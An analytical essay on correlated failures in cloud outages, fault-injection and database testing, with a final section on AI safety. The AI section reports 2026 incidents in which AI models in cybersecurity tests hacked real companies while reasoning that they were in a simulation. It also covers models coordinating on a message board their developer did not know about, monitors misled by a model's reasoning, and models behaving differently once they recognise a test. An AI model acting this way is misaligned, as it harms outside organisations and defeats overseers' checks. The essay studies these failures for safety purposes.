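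Early explanations are unreliable even when the company has no wish to mislead. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects Microsoft's statements as they appeared. Microsoft first said that a core process was becoming overwhelmed, then that servers were failing automated health checks. It later blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity whose effects had surfaced after a recent change, and two days after the outage ended it blamed the July update. Most of these explanations can be true at once, because they describe different points in the same chain of events. But in its preliminary report Microsoft attributed the missing 14 percent of capacity to "an unrelated issue from the previous day", while in the final report it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Perhaps the maintenance was the issue, or went wrong. A researcher who relied on the preliminary report would have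 coded the cause as an accident rather than a decision.

These reports explain decisions less than anything else. AWS discloses that it had no procedure for restarting its lease managers, which is believable because it is embarrassing to admit, but it does not explain why. Perhaps nobody had thought of the situation, or perhaps somebody had proposed a procedure and lost the argument over whose time it would take. The difference is crucial for a study of overconfidence. Cloudflare attributes the faulty database query to "assumptions made in the past", without saying who made them or whether anyone had questioned them since.

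Outsiders guess at what operators don't explain. The commentator Goodwins told Al Jazeera that experienced engineers had left Microsoft and taken with them the knowledge of how its systems fit together. This is plausible, but it would fit almost any outage at a company that has lost staff. Bank executives and the National Security Agency reportedly told Congress that the November outages were related to work to fix security holes. Hochstein found explicit reporting of that link for only one of the nine outages, the agency's own.

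The reports also include little about protections that worked, which a fair judgement of a design would need. AWS mentions that machines already running stayed healthy throughout and that customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. These are large successes for the design, but they get only a sentence or two each because the document is meant to explain what went wrong.

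Neither Amazon nor Cloudflare mentions having considered another company's failure beforehand, although Cloudflare's outage came only four weeks after Amazon's. Microsoft's engineers had a year to read Amazon's report. The cap on removing capacity would not have helped them, because their servers really had stopped responding. Limiting incoming work when queues grew long might have slowed the collapse. If someone at Microsoft considered that idea and decided that their gateway was different, the evidence would be in an email or meeting minutes.

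## Tests that look for behaviour no single part shows

Incident reports describe failures that customers have already suffered. Engineers can find some of these failures earlier, but they must test parts together to find those that arise between parts. *Workflow "Wait until condition" steps silently failing* (2026), a report from the analytics software company PostHog, describes a small example. One part of the software queued paused jobs and later resumed them, while another discarded duplicates. A job's identifier changed format between the two, and the duplicate check then blocked jobs that were not duplicates. Each part passed its own tests, but no test sent a job with a realistic identifier through both. Customers saw the affected workflows marked "completed", and the fault went unnoticed for 23 days.

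### Breaking a live service on purpose

Netflix deliberately breaks parts of its video service while customers are using it. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, so engineers have to design services that can lose any one machine. Once a month, Netflix also simulates the failure of a whole Amazon region by sending that region's customers elsewhere. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so the drill tests moving customers but not how a partly failed region behaves.

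Netflix experiments on the live service because its engineers cannot build a full copy, and a copy would differ from the original anyway, as Microsoft's laboratory did from its gateway. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain how a later system limits the harm. Their example is the bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching:

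1. An engineer states a hypothesis, in this case that people can still watch videos if the bookmarks service fails.
2. The system randomly picks 1 percent of active users for the experiment and another 1 percent as a control group. The service that requests bookmarks runs on 180 servers, and the system gives each group its own small copy of it on two servers.
3. For the experimental group only, every request for a bookmark returns an error.
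4. The system counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, and stops early if the experiment is hurting customers too much.

Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, and together they may affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any region.

One experiment added a delay of about 900 milliseconds to calls from one service to another. Such calls share a pool of threads, ten by default, each of which can wait for only one answer at a time. If every call takes 0.9 seconds, ten threads can complete only about 11 calls a second. The pool filled up, so the software rejected further calls and for a while gave every user a substitute answer. The time limit on each call was too long for a pool of that size, a fault that engineers could not have found by checking either setting alone. The fix was to shorten the time limit. Other experiments showed that some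 services mattered more to the business than their owners had thought.

Between one and four engineers spent about three years building the system. Few teams used it when they had to design their own experiments, so the central team began generating experiments automatically. Its members then had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which they found slow and tedious.

The experiments also missed some failures. In one, a service returned errors and the rest of Netflix coped well. Later, all of that service's servers disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them, which caused an incident. An experiment could also miss a fault that affects only one brand of television, because the total number of video starts may barely change. Nor can an experiment on 1 percent of users show what happens when everyone retries at once. During the San Francisco blackout, for example,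 Waymo's remote staff would probably have had no trouble answering 1 percent of the fleet.

### Switching off a service that hardly ever fails

A planned outage can reveal that services depend on another service that their engineers assumed would always be available. Google's Chubby service helps programs coordinate, for example to agree on which of several copies is in charge. Its worldwide version, which keeps copies in different regions, failed so rarely that engineers elsewhere in Google came to assume it never would, and built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that users noticed.

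Google decided to keep Chubby from being much more reliable than promised. If real failures in a quarter have not used up the downtime that Chubby's target allows (about 13 minutes for a target of 99.99 percent, for example), engineers switch it off on purpose. A team that has recently made its service depend on Chubby then discovers the dependency while people are ready to deal with it.

Switching off a service as a test disrupts users of any other service that was not ready for the outage. A short test can also miss a dependence that takes longer to do harm. When Amazon's DynamoDB was unreachable in October 2025, the leases on EC2's servers ran out gradually over nearly three hours. A test that switched DynamoDB off for a few minutes might have left most of those leases intact.

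### Pushing the load past collapse and back

Engineers can test a system's capacity by raising traffic until responses become too slow. If they stop there, they cannot detect a metastable failure, in which the system does not recover after traffic comes back down. A more useful test is to raise traffic past the point of collapse, return it to normal and keep it there.

In the earlier retry storm, a server that could answer 35 requests a step stayed overloaded at 30 new requests a step, because clients sent each request at least twice. New requests would have to fall below 18 a step for the server to start catching up. Without retries, it would recover at anything under 35. A large gap between the load that breaks a system and the load at which it recovers is a sign of a feedback loop.

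In a load test, the artificial clients have to resend late requests, as real ones do. The engineers also have to keep traffic running after the surge ends. Otherwise the queue drains and the system appears to have recovered by itself.

Such tests are slow to set up, and too dangerous to run on a live service without a way to shed load quickly.

### Checking every order of events in a design

Model checking examines a design instead of a running system. Engineers describe the system's possible states, the steps each part can take, and the rules that must always hold. A program then tries every possible order of steps and reports any sequence that breaks a rule.

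The race between Amazon's DNS updaters shows why this helps. In a simplified version, the first updater checks the age of an old plan, then writes it. The second checks the age of a new plan, writes it, then deletes old plans. These five steps can happen in ten orders. In two of them, the first updater checks its plan before the second writes the new one, then writes the old plan just before the clean-up, which deletes it even though it is now the live plan. In two more, the old plan ends up replacing the new one.

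A test on real machines finds the deletion only if a delay happens at exactly the wrong moment, but a model checker tries all ten orders. The number of orders grows quickly as programs get longer. Two programs with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so engineers have to leave a lot of detail out of the model.

Amazon's engineers have used a language called TLA+ for this kind of work since 2011. Chris Newcombe and colleagues, including Brooker, reported in 2015 that engineers had used it to find a defect in DynamoDB that could lose customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the defect, and the shortest sequence leading to the loss had 35 steps. They also reported that engineers could learn the language and get useful results in two or three weeks.

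Checking one part of DynamoDB could not protect it from a race in the separate software that updated its addresses. A correct design can also be coded incorrectly. Newcombe and colleagues had also found no practical way to predict retry storms, in which every program follows its rules and the system still makes progress, but far too slowly to be useful. Farahbakhsh and colleagues more recently tried to close this gap with a method for checking how parts can harm each other.

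### Replaying a whole system in simulation

Deterministic simulation tests the real code but simulates everything that would normally vary between runs, including the clock, network and disk. One starting number determines every delay, crash and lost message. If a run fails, engineers can restart it with the same number and watch the same failure again. This is especially useful for defects that they often cannot reproduce on real machines.

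TigerBeetle, a database for recording financial transfers, relies heavily on simulation for testing. Its simulator runs a whole cluster of database servers, sets their clocks wrong, corrupts what they read from disk, and loses and reorders their messages. In *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, an outside analysis that the company paid for, Kingsbury (2025) attributes much of the database's robustness to simulation and other automated tests.

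The main difficulty is that programmers have to write the software from the start so that it never uses the real clock, network or disk directly, because this is hard to change later. As an alternative, a company called Antithesis offers an environment that makes the software running inside it behave deterministically.

### Jepsen's checks of what makers claim

A company that tests its own product chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. The closest thing to a controlled check of makers' claims comes from Jepsen, Kingsbury's testing firm. Jepsen runs a database on real machines and sends it random operations while crashing servers and cutting network links. It then checks whether the answers fit the guarantees in the database's documentation. Jepsen has tested more than two dozen databases, queues and similar systems since 2013.

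MariaDB Galera Cluster keeps copies of a database on several servers and was documented as having "no lost transactions". In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested it without payment and found that it lost transactions it had already confirmed to the customer. In a one-minute test, he crashed all the servers at about the same time. One row contained the values 53, 56, 57, 58 and 71 just before the crash, but all five were gone after the restart and never came back.

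The loss came mainly from a setting that lets a server confirm a transaction before saving it to disk. MariaDB's documentation described this setting as safer for a cluster, because "inconsistencies can always be fixed by recovering from another node". That works if one server fails, but a flood or a cooling failure can stop all of them. The recommendation rested on the common but mistaken assumption that redundant parts fail independently. With the stricter setting, losses were much rarer, but crashes combined with network faults still caused one every few hours of testing. Kingsbury thinks these losses are unlikely to affect real users.

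MariaDB's documentation also claimed a level of protection that rules out *lost updates*. Suppose two programs each add money to an account containing $100. The first reads the balance, the second adds $50, and the first then adds $20 to the balance it read earlier and writes $120, which erases the $50. Kingsbury found lost updates even in healthy clusters, where nothing had failed. He had reported a related problem in 2015, when the makers had deliberately left out a protection and a simulated bank could lose or create money. All four of the problems he reported in 2026 were still unresolved when he published.

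A similar trade-off exists in NATS, a system that passes messages between programs. Jepsen (2026) found that by default NATS saved data to disk only once every two minutes, and that a power failure at a single server, combined with a network fault, could cause NATS to lose messages it had already confirmed. Synadia, the company behind NATS, describes the interval as a choice between speed and durability, which is reasonable if customers know they are making that choice.

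TigerBeetle's makers had tested it far more heavily. The company promised *strong serializability*, meaning the database behaves as if it handled requests one at a time, in an order that agrees with real time. Kingsbury found that searches with two or more conditions often left out results, even in a healthy cluster. One search returned only one transfer when it should have returned nine. The database had confirmed one of the missing transfers five seconds before the search began.

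To answer such a search, the database moves through one time-ordered list for each condition. If the next entry is from two o'clock in one list and five o'clock in the other, nothing between those times can match both conditions, so the database skips the first list ahead to five o'clock. After some skips, a check meant to prevent reading the same block twice caused the database to treat the list as finished, so it returned only the results it had found by then.

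Kingsbury also found that stopping one server could make the whole cluster extremely slow. In one test with three servers, requests went from taking at most 50 milliseconds to about 100 seconds, and stayed slow until he restarted the stopped server almost 1,000 seconds later. TigerBeetle's servers passed new data round a ring, so one dead server could keep the data from reaching the servers after it. The company fixed this and the search defect, and extended its simulator to measure speed during faults. Kingsbury found no violations of the promised strong serializability in the later versions he tested.

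These analyses are much better evidence about makers' claims than stories of boasts followed by outages, because the claim is written down before the test, which does not depend on an outage having happened. They do not show how often makers' claims are false, since Jepsen tests systems whose makers hire it or that it chooses itself. Some systems do well. Jepsen found no problems with the basic read and write operations of the database etcd in 2020, and it found that another database, Datomic, gave stronger guarantees between transactions than its maker claimed. A clean result does not prove a claim, because the checking software can itself have bugs. Jepsen fixed a major one in October 2026.

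A maker can also use a good result to claim that it is better than its rivals. Jepsen's 2019 analysis, *FaunaDB 2.5.4*, found 19 issues, almost all of which Fauna fixed during the work. Fauna then told customers that its database now met reliability levels that no other tested database had met. The claim described the repaired version and had more evidence behind it than most. But Jepsen had tested the rivals at other times and with other tests, and some of them may also have improved since.

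### A test plan for the three servers

The invented web site's three servers can each answer 100 requests a second, and on busy days they receive 240 between them. Netflix can limit an experiment to 1 percent of its users, but one server is a third of this site. The firm therefore rents a copy of the site for a day and sends it artificial visitors who press reload after waiting five seconds. Before starting, it writes down a plan:

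| Part of the plan | What the firm decides |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | If one server stops for 60 seconds on a busy day, visitors may have to wait, but the site is back to normal within a minute of the server's return |
| Fault | Stop one server for 60 seconds, then restart it |
| Size | One server in three, on the copy, at 240 requests a second; later, one server on the live site on an ordinary morning, at 180 |
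| Stopping rule | On the copy, let the site collapse. On the live site, restart the server if more than 2 percent of requests fail over any 15 seconds; if failures continue, refuse new visitors until the queue is empty |
| Measure of recovery | The share of visitors who get a correct answer within two seconds without reloading, for ten minutes after the restart and with traffic unchanged |
| Result that would change the design | That share is still below its earlier level one minute after the restart |

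Simple arithmetic predicts that the site will fail the test on the copy. Two servers can answer 200 of the 240 requests a second, so the queue grows by 40 a second. After 25 seconds it contains 1,000 requests. New visitors then wait five seconds, so they start to reload. If the servers cannot tell that a visitor has given up on the earlier request, they soon have to handle at least 480 requests a second. When the third server returns, capacity rises to only 300 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing.

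If the server had been away for only 20 seconds, the queue would have reached 800 requests and cleared about 13 seconds after its return. The firm should test both lengths, because a team that tried only the shorter one would conclude that the site recovers. The test is worth running even though the firm can calculate the result, since the real load balancer may have a queue limit or a retry setting that nobody remembers.

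If the site fails the test, the firm could add a fourth server so that losing one on a busy day wouldn't create a queue. But a big enough surge could still start the feedback loop. The firm could instead limit the queue to 600 requests, which two servers can clear in three seconds, and show everyone else a message to come back later. Some of those people will reload at once, so the firm would have to run the test again.

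The stopping rule has two steps because restarting the server removes the fault but may not end the overload. An automatic stop that only removed the fault would falsely reassure testers in the kind of failure the test is meant to find.

The firm should also repeat the test on the copy with a server whose disk is full. That server answers instantly with error pages, so it receives most of the visitors. A team that tested only clean shutdowns would have missed this, much as Netflix missed the servers that disappeared from its directory.

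Managers may refuse the live test because they expect it to take the site down. In InfoQ's *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, Hochstein, who worked on Netflix's fault-injection tools, argues that this reluctance is useful because people who know an experiment will break the system already know what they need to fix. A refusal is also better evidence of what a firm believes about its design than its advertising is.

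### Faults that nobody thought of

None of the tests in this plan would find the software defect that crashes all three servers on 29 February. An engineer could find it within minutes by setting the servers' clocks to that date, but would first have to think of leap years, and one who did would probably have checked the code for them already. Fault injection can therefore confirm that a system survives the failures its designers worried about, but the system remains just as exposed to failures they didn't consider.

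Hochstein similarly objects that chaos experiments usually break one thing at a time, while real incidents combine several failures. Testing every combination is impractical. With 100 possible faults, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At 40 experiments a week, the pairs would take more than two years and the groups of three about 78 years. He thinks chaos experiments are most valuable for making engineers design for a type of failure, and afterwards for catching changes that undo the protection.

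*Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) includes copying faults from real events in its rules for chaos engineering experiments. This lets a team test for some failures it might not have imagined, including those that happened to a rival, but not for failures that have not yet happened to anyone.

Random search can test combinations that people would miss, because a computer chooses them. If a simulator started each run on a random date, about 4,400 runs would give a 95 percent chance of including a 29 February, even if nobody had thought of leap years. Simulated runs take little enough computing time to make this practical.

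However, whoever writes the program that makes the random choices also decides their range. If the programmer limits the day to between 1 and 28, to avoid impossible dates such as 30 February, the simulator could run a billion times without finding the defect. By the rule of three, a billion clean runs would show only that failures are extremely rare among the dates that the program can generate.

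TigerBeetle's engineers made a mistake of this kind. The company had about 20 *fuzzers*, programs that test software with random inputs, and four of them ran searches. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why all four missed the defect that Kingsbury found. Two never combined conditions. The other two did, but they created records in a regular pattern, so the matching records sat next to each other in every list and the database never had to skip ahead. The engineers had used this pattern because it let them check an answer by counting matches instead of building a full model of the database. Once they generated records and searches at random and checked every result against a detailed model, the fuzzer found the defect easily.

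Kingsbury's test found it first because he wrote his own generator and model, which ran to more than 1,600 lines. An outside tester probably won't share all of the insiders' blind spots, but will still have some. Kingsbury's tests of MariaDB, for example, did not cover slow networks, wrong clocks or damaged disks.

Random search still requires someone to think of the kind of fault, if not the particular case. TigerBeetle's simulator already damaged data on its simulated disks, but always a whole sector, a block of many bytes. The database detected and repaired the corrupt sector. Kingsbury changed single bits, some of them in unused space that the database's main check for damage did not cover. A second check then found a nonzero value where there should have been a zero, and the server crashed, even though no customer data was damaged.

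## Evidence from AI systems and their safeguards

Before AI companies release a new model, they test how well it can break into computers. In a common exercise, the model receives a fictional target and has to find a secret hidden on another machine. The testers leave off the safeguards used in the public version to learn what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the model cannot reach outside systems, and in 2026 several companies discovered that their models had reached such systems.

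### One supplier, four companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude entered the real systems of outside organisations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed.

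A week later, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered another company's systems. Irregular called this "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). On 18 September, Google confirmed three incidents from May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). By then, OpenAI had traced more of its own incidents to Irregular's environment. Irregular then said the breaches in its tests at all four companies were the same issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

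This was a common-cause failure that came from a latent defect. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January, so the faulty setup had gone unnoticed for about six months. The four companies had different models but shared a supplier, so they were not the independent tests of whether AI developers can contain their systems that they had appeared to be.

Correcting the configuration of Irregular, the shared supplier, would not have prevented two of that summer's incidents. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, not through a connection left open. In the other incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had deliberately given the models internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that a small number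 of runs used that access against real systems.

Neither the companies' disclosures nor the news reports include a claim by any company, made before its own incident came out, that its tests were safer than OpenAI's. Anthropic has always described itself as focused on safety, but that is a general claim, not a response to a rival's failure. When OpenAI's failure became public, Anthropic looked harder at its own system and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the search. The incidents therefore show that the companies shared a failure mode, not that one dismissed a rival's accident.

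In July, Anthropic listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's: it had found them through its own review, its models had used an open connection, and its newest model had stopped when it realised that the target was real. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the degree to which models behave as their developers intend. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The open connection did distinguish the incidents from OpenAI's, but it explained how the models got out, not what they did next.

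Google had known about the incident since the end of July but judged that it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Anyone who compared the AI companies' records in August would have wrongly concluded that Google was the only one without an incident.

### Re-running the incidents with different evidence

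Most current models write out their reasoning before they act. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems then installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. An unreleased research model entered an unrelated company's system and stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

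If the models had been misinformed, as the July explanation held, better information should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models at chosen points in the records and changing what they saw. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, so evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference. The model acted against the company's site in 67 percent of re-runs, compared with 69 percent before. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 apparently needed to learn that it had no permission.

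Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to write about possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training. Many training tasks take place on imitation websites, so a model may learn to assume that an unfamiliar setting is an imitation too. The company also disclosed a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazier. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs,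 and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

Incident reports seldom explain a decision this fully. The people who made it had test results, but the tests did not cover the situation in which the difference would matter. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits.

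### Whether the other safeguards would have failed too

A developer that doubts its model's training can add other layers of protection. Anthropic replayed the three main incidents through safeguards that it uses elsewhere but had not used in these tests.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that ends a session when it detects hacking | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
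| Check on each action before the model takes it | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Monitor that reads the records afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, once the model had described the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The monitor in the last row is an AI model, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent of the actions. The false conclusion that the setting was simulated had therefore weakened two layers of protection. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, from the same family as the model it was checking. A monitor from another company might have been less likely to accept the same reasoning, but Anthropic reports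 no such comparison.

The safeguards did not all fail together. The check on each action did worst on the research model, while the monitor did worst on Mythos 5. This is mildly encouraging, although three incidents are far too few to estimate how often the failures coincide. The filter caught everything partly because it flags any hacking exercise, which is why Anthropic does not use it in these tests. A single decision to run without safeguards can remove several layers at once, however different they are.

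### Ten safeguards in theory

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards can give a badly wrong estimate of risk, for the same reason it can with redundant servers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, where harm occurs only if all ten fail.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all ten fail |
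|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 in 10 |

In the second case, the other nine safeguards add nothing. The first figure is also very sensitive to shared causes of failure. If only 1 percent of each safeguard's failures came from a cause that disabled all ten (a beta factor of 0.01), that cause alone would defeat them about once in 1,000 times, which is ten million times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

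A less reliable safeguard can be the better one to add. Suppose a developer has one safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time and can add a second. Candidate A fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first safeguard also fails, so both would fail together 5 percent of the time. Candidate B fails 20 percent of the time, but independently of the first safeguard, so both would fail together 2 percent of the time.

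Dung and Mai then asked which conditions would defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe:

- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* replaces some of those people with another model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training* uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
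- *Representation engineering* changes the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger system on the results.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

| Condition | Techniques that it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
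| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to feign good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour spreads to others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
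| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already build models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that used all three would have much less protection than it might expect from three separate techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

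This comparison rests on careful argument, not measurement. It records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it. Some entries are also debatable, because Dung and Mai's summary table is more favourable to two techniques than their discussion is. The discussion suggests that iterated amplification may be open to feigned aims and collusion, and it counts extreme abilities as a weakness of Scientist AI. The comparison also omits monitoring, the kind of protection that Anthropic's replays examined.

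### The same wrong answers from different models

Correlation between language models' mistakes is easier to measure, because a researcher can give many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

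Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. A firm that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get a less independent check than it expects, particularly if it chooses the best model from each company.

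Suppose one model answers questions, a second checks each answer by working out its own, and both are wrong on 50 questions. If their wrong answers matched a third of the time, the check would miss about 17 of those errors. If they matched 60 percent of the time, it would miss 30.

Knight and Leveson measured how often their 27 student programs failed on the same input, which is not quite the same as how often two models agree when both are wrong. Two models could rarely be wrong together and still give the same answer whenever they were. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement between accurate models, since models that all gave the right answer would be marked wrong. But both results suggest that separately built systems do not fail independently, and language models also learn from much of the same text.

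### Teams of agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers often combine several agents, for example one that plans a program, one that writes it and one that checks it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how such teams fail. The researchers worked with human experts to read 150 records of teams at work and sort the failures into 14 kinds. The experts' agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to classify more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

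Just over 40% of the failures came from how people had set up the team of agents, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About a third arose between agents, for example when one withheld information another needed or ignored what another had told it. Most of the rest came from poor checking of the finished work. These shares describe systems built on models that are now well out of date, and they do not show whether a single agent would have done better. As with the retry storm, testing each agent alone could easily miss the failures between agents.

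In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the problem was instead that the agents communicated too well. Fortune (2026) reported that before the breach, the models had used an internal message board, without the company's knowledge, to help one another with tasks. Testing one agent with an empty message board would not have shown this.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the incident, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of its eight production models carried out the simulated attack, so access to the notes was evidently not enough to cause it in this simulation. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. The experimenters wrote the notes themselves and gave them to a single agent, so the simulation could not show how a team of agents might develop such a plan by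 itself.

### When the model recognises the test

Engineers who test a server assume it will handle a test request like any other, but a language model can notice that a task looks artificial, write that it may be in a test, and behave differently as a result. The OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognise tests in this way and occasionally change their behaviour.

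A test can be useful even if the model often suspects that it is being tested. If the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair sample. Test results are misleading if the model can tell tests from ordinary work, or acts differently when it thinks it can. In Anthropic's incidents, some of the models made the opposite mistake and took the real internet for part of an exercise.

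peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such change in behaviour, using a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. Adding a single line, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, cut this to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

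If the effect is real, more testing would not correct it. A developer could run the task 10,000 times with that line included and report a precise rate of 7 percent, even though the rate without the line would be 34 percent. The rule of three has the same weakness, because it holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the trials.

Hsu and Arnesen compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

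These findings seem to conflict with peralice's, but the line added in peralice's experiment mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. It may have worked because it revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated its own incidents as tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But whenever a model took such an action, it had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning. The tests may therefore exaggerate how dangerous the models are, while a model that recognises a test and behaves well in it would look too safe. A developer cannot fix this just by adding a safety margin, because it does not know whether the test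 overstates or understates the danger.

A test that uses the real internet is harder for a model to recognise than one that uses a sealed imitation, but it also lets the model do real damage. After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened control of internet access and begun to monitor the tests as they ran.

Developers can also monitor models in use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But monitoring is also becoming less reliable, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and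 colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. A developer that relies on monitoring because it doubts its tests should therefore not assume that the two will fail independently.

### Where telephone networks and reactors are a poor guide

Older lessons about shared causes of failure apply to AI systems with little change. Every copy of a model has the same trained tendencies, much as AT&T's 114 switches ran the same program. Four companies depended on Irregular's environment, as many websites depended on Cloudflare. Workday's outage also began with a safety exercise that touched live systems.

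The open internet connection was an ordinary engineering fault. Someone could have checked for it, without knowing how language models work, by trying to reach the internet from the test machines before the exercise began. Anthropic accepts that careful checks of this kind would have helped.

A language model's behaviour results from the training material, tasks and rewards its developers choose, rather than from a specification. AT&T's engineers could compare their program with what they had meant it to do and trace the collapse to one misplaced command. When a language model's reasoning leads it to disregard a warning, there is no line of code to correct and no written design to examine by model checking. Developers can change the training and see whether the behaviour improves, but they may not know what else has changed.

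Switches and reactors also don't change their behavior because they are being tested. Ordinary machines do this only if people build them to, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Investigators could find that software and the people responsible for it. A language model may learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, and its written reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it.

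Records of past failures are less useful for AI systems than for nuclear plants, where analysts have decades of data on similar pumps and valves. AI companies replace their models within months, and the new model may have different weaknesses from the one researchers measured.

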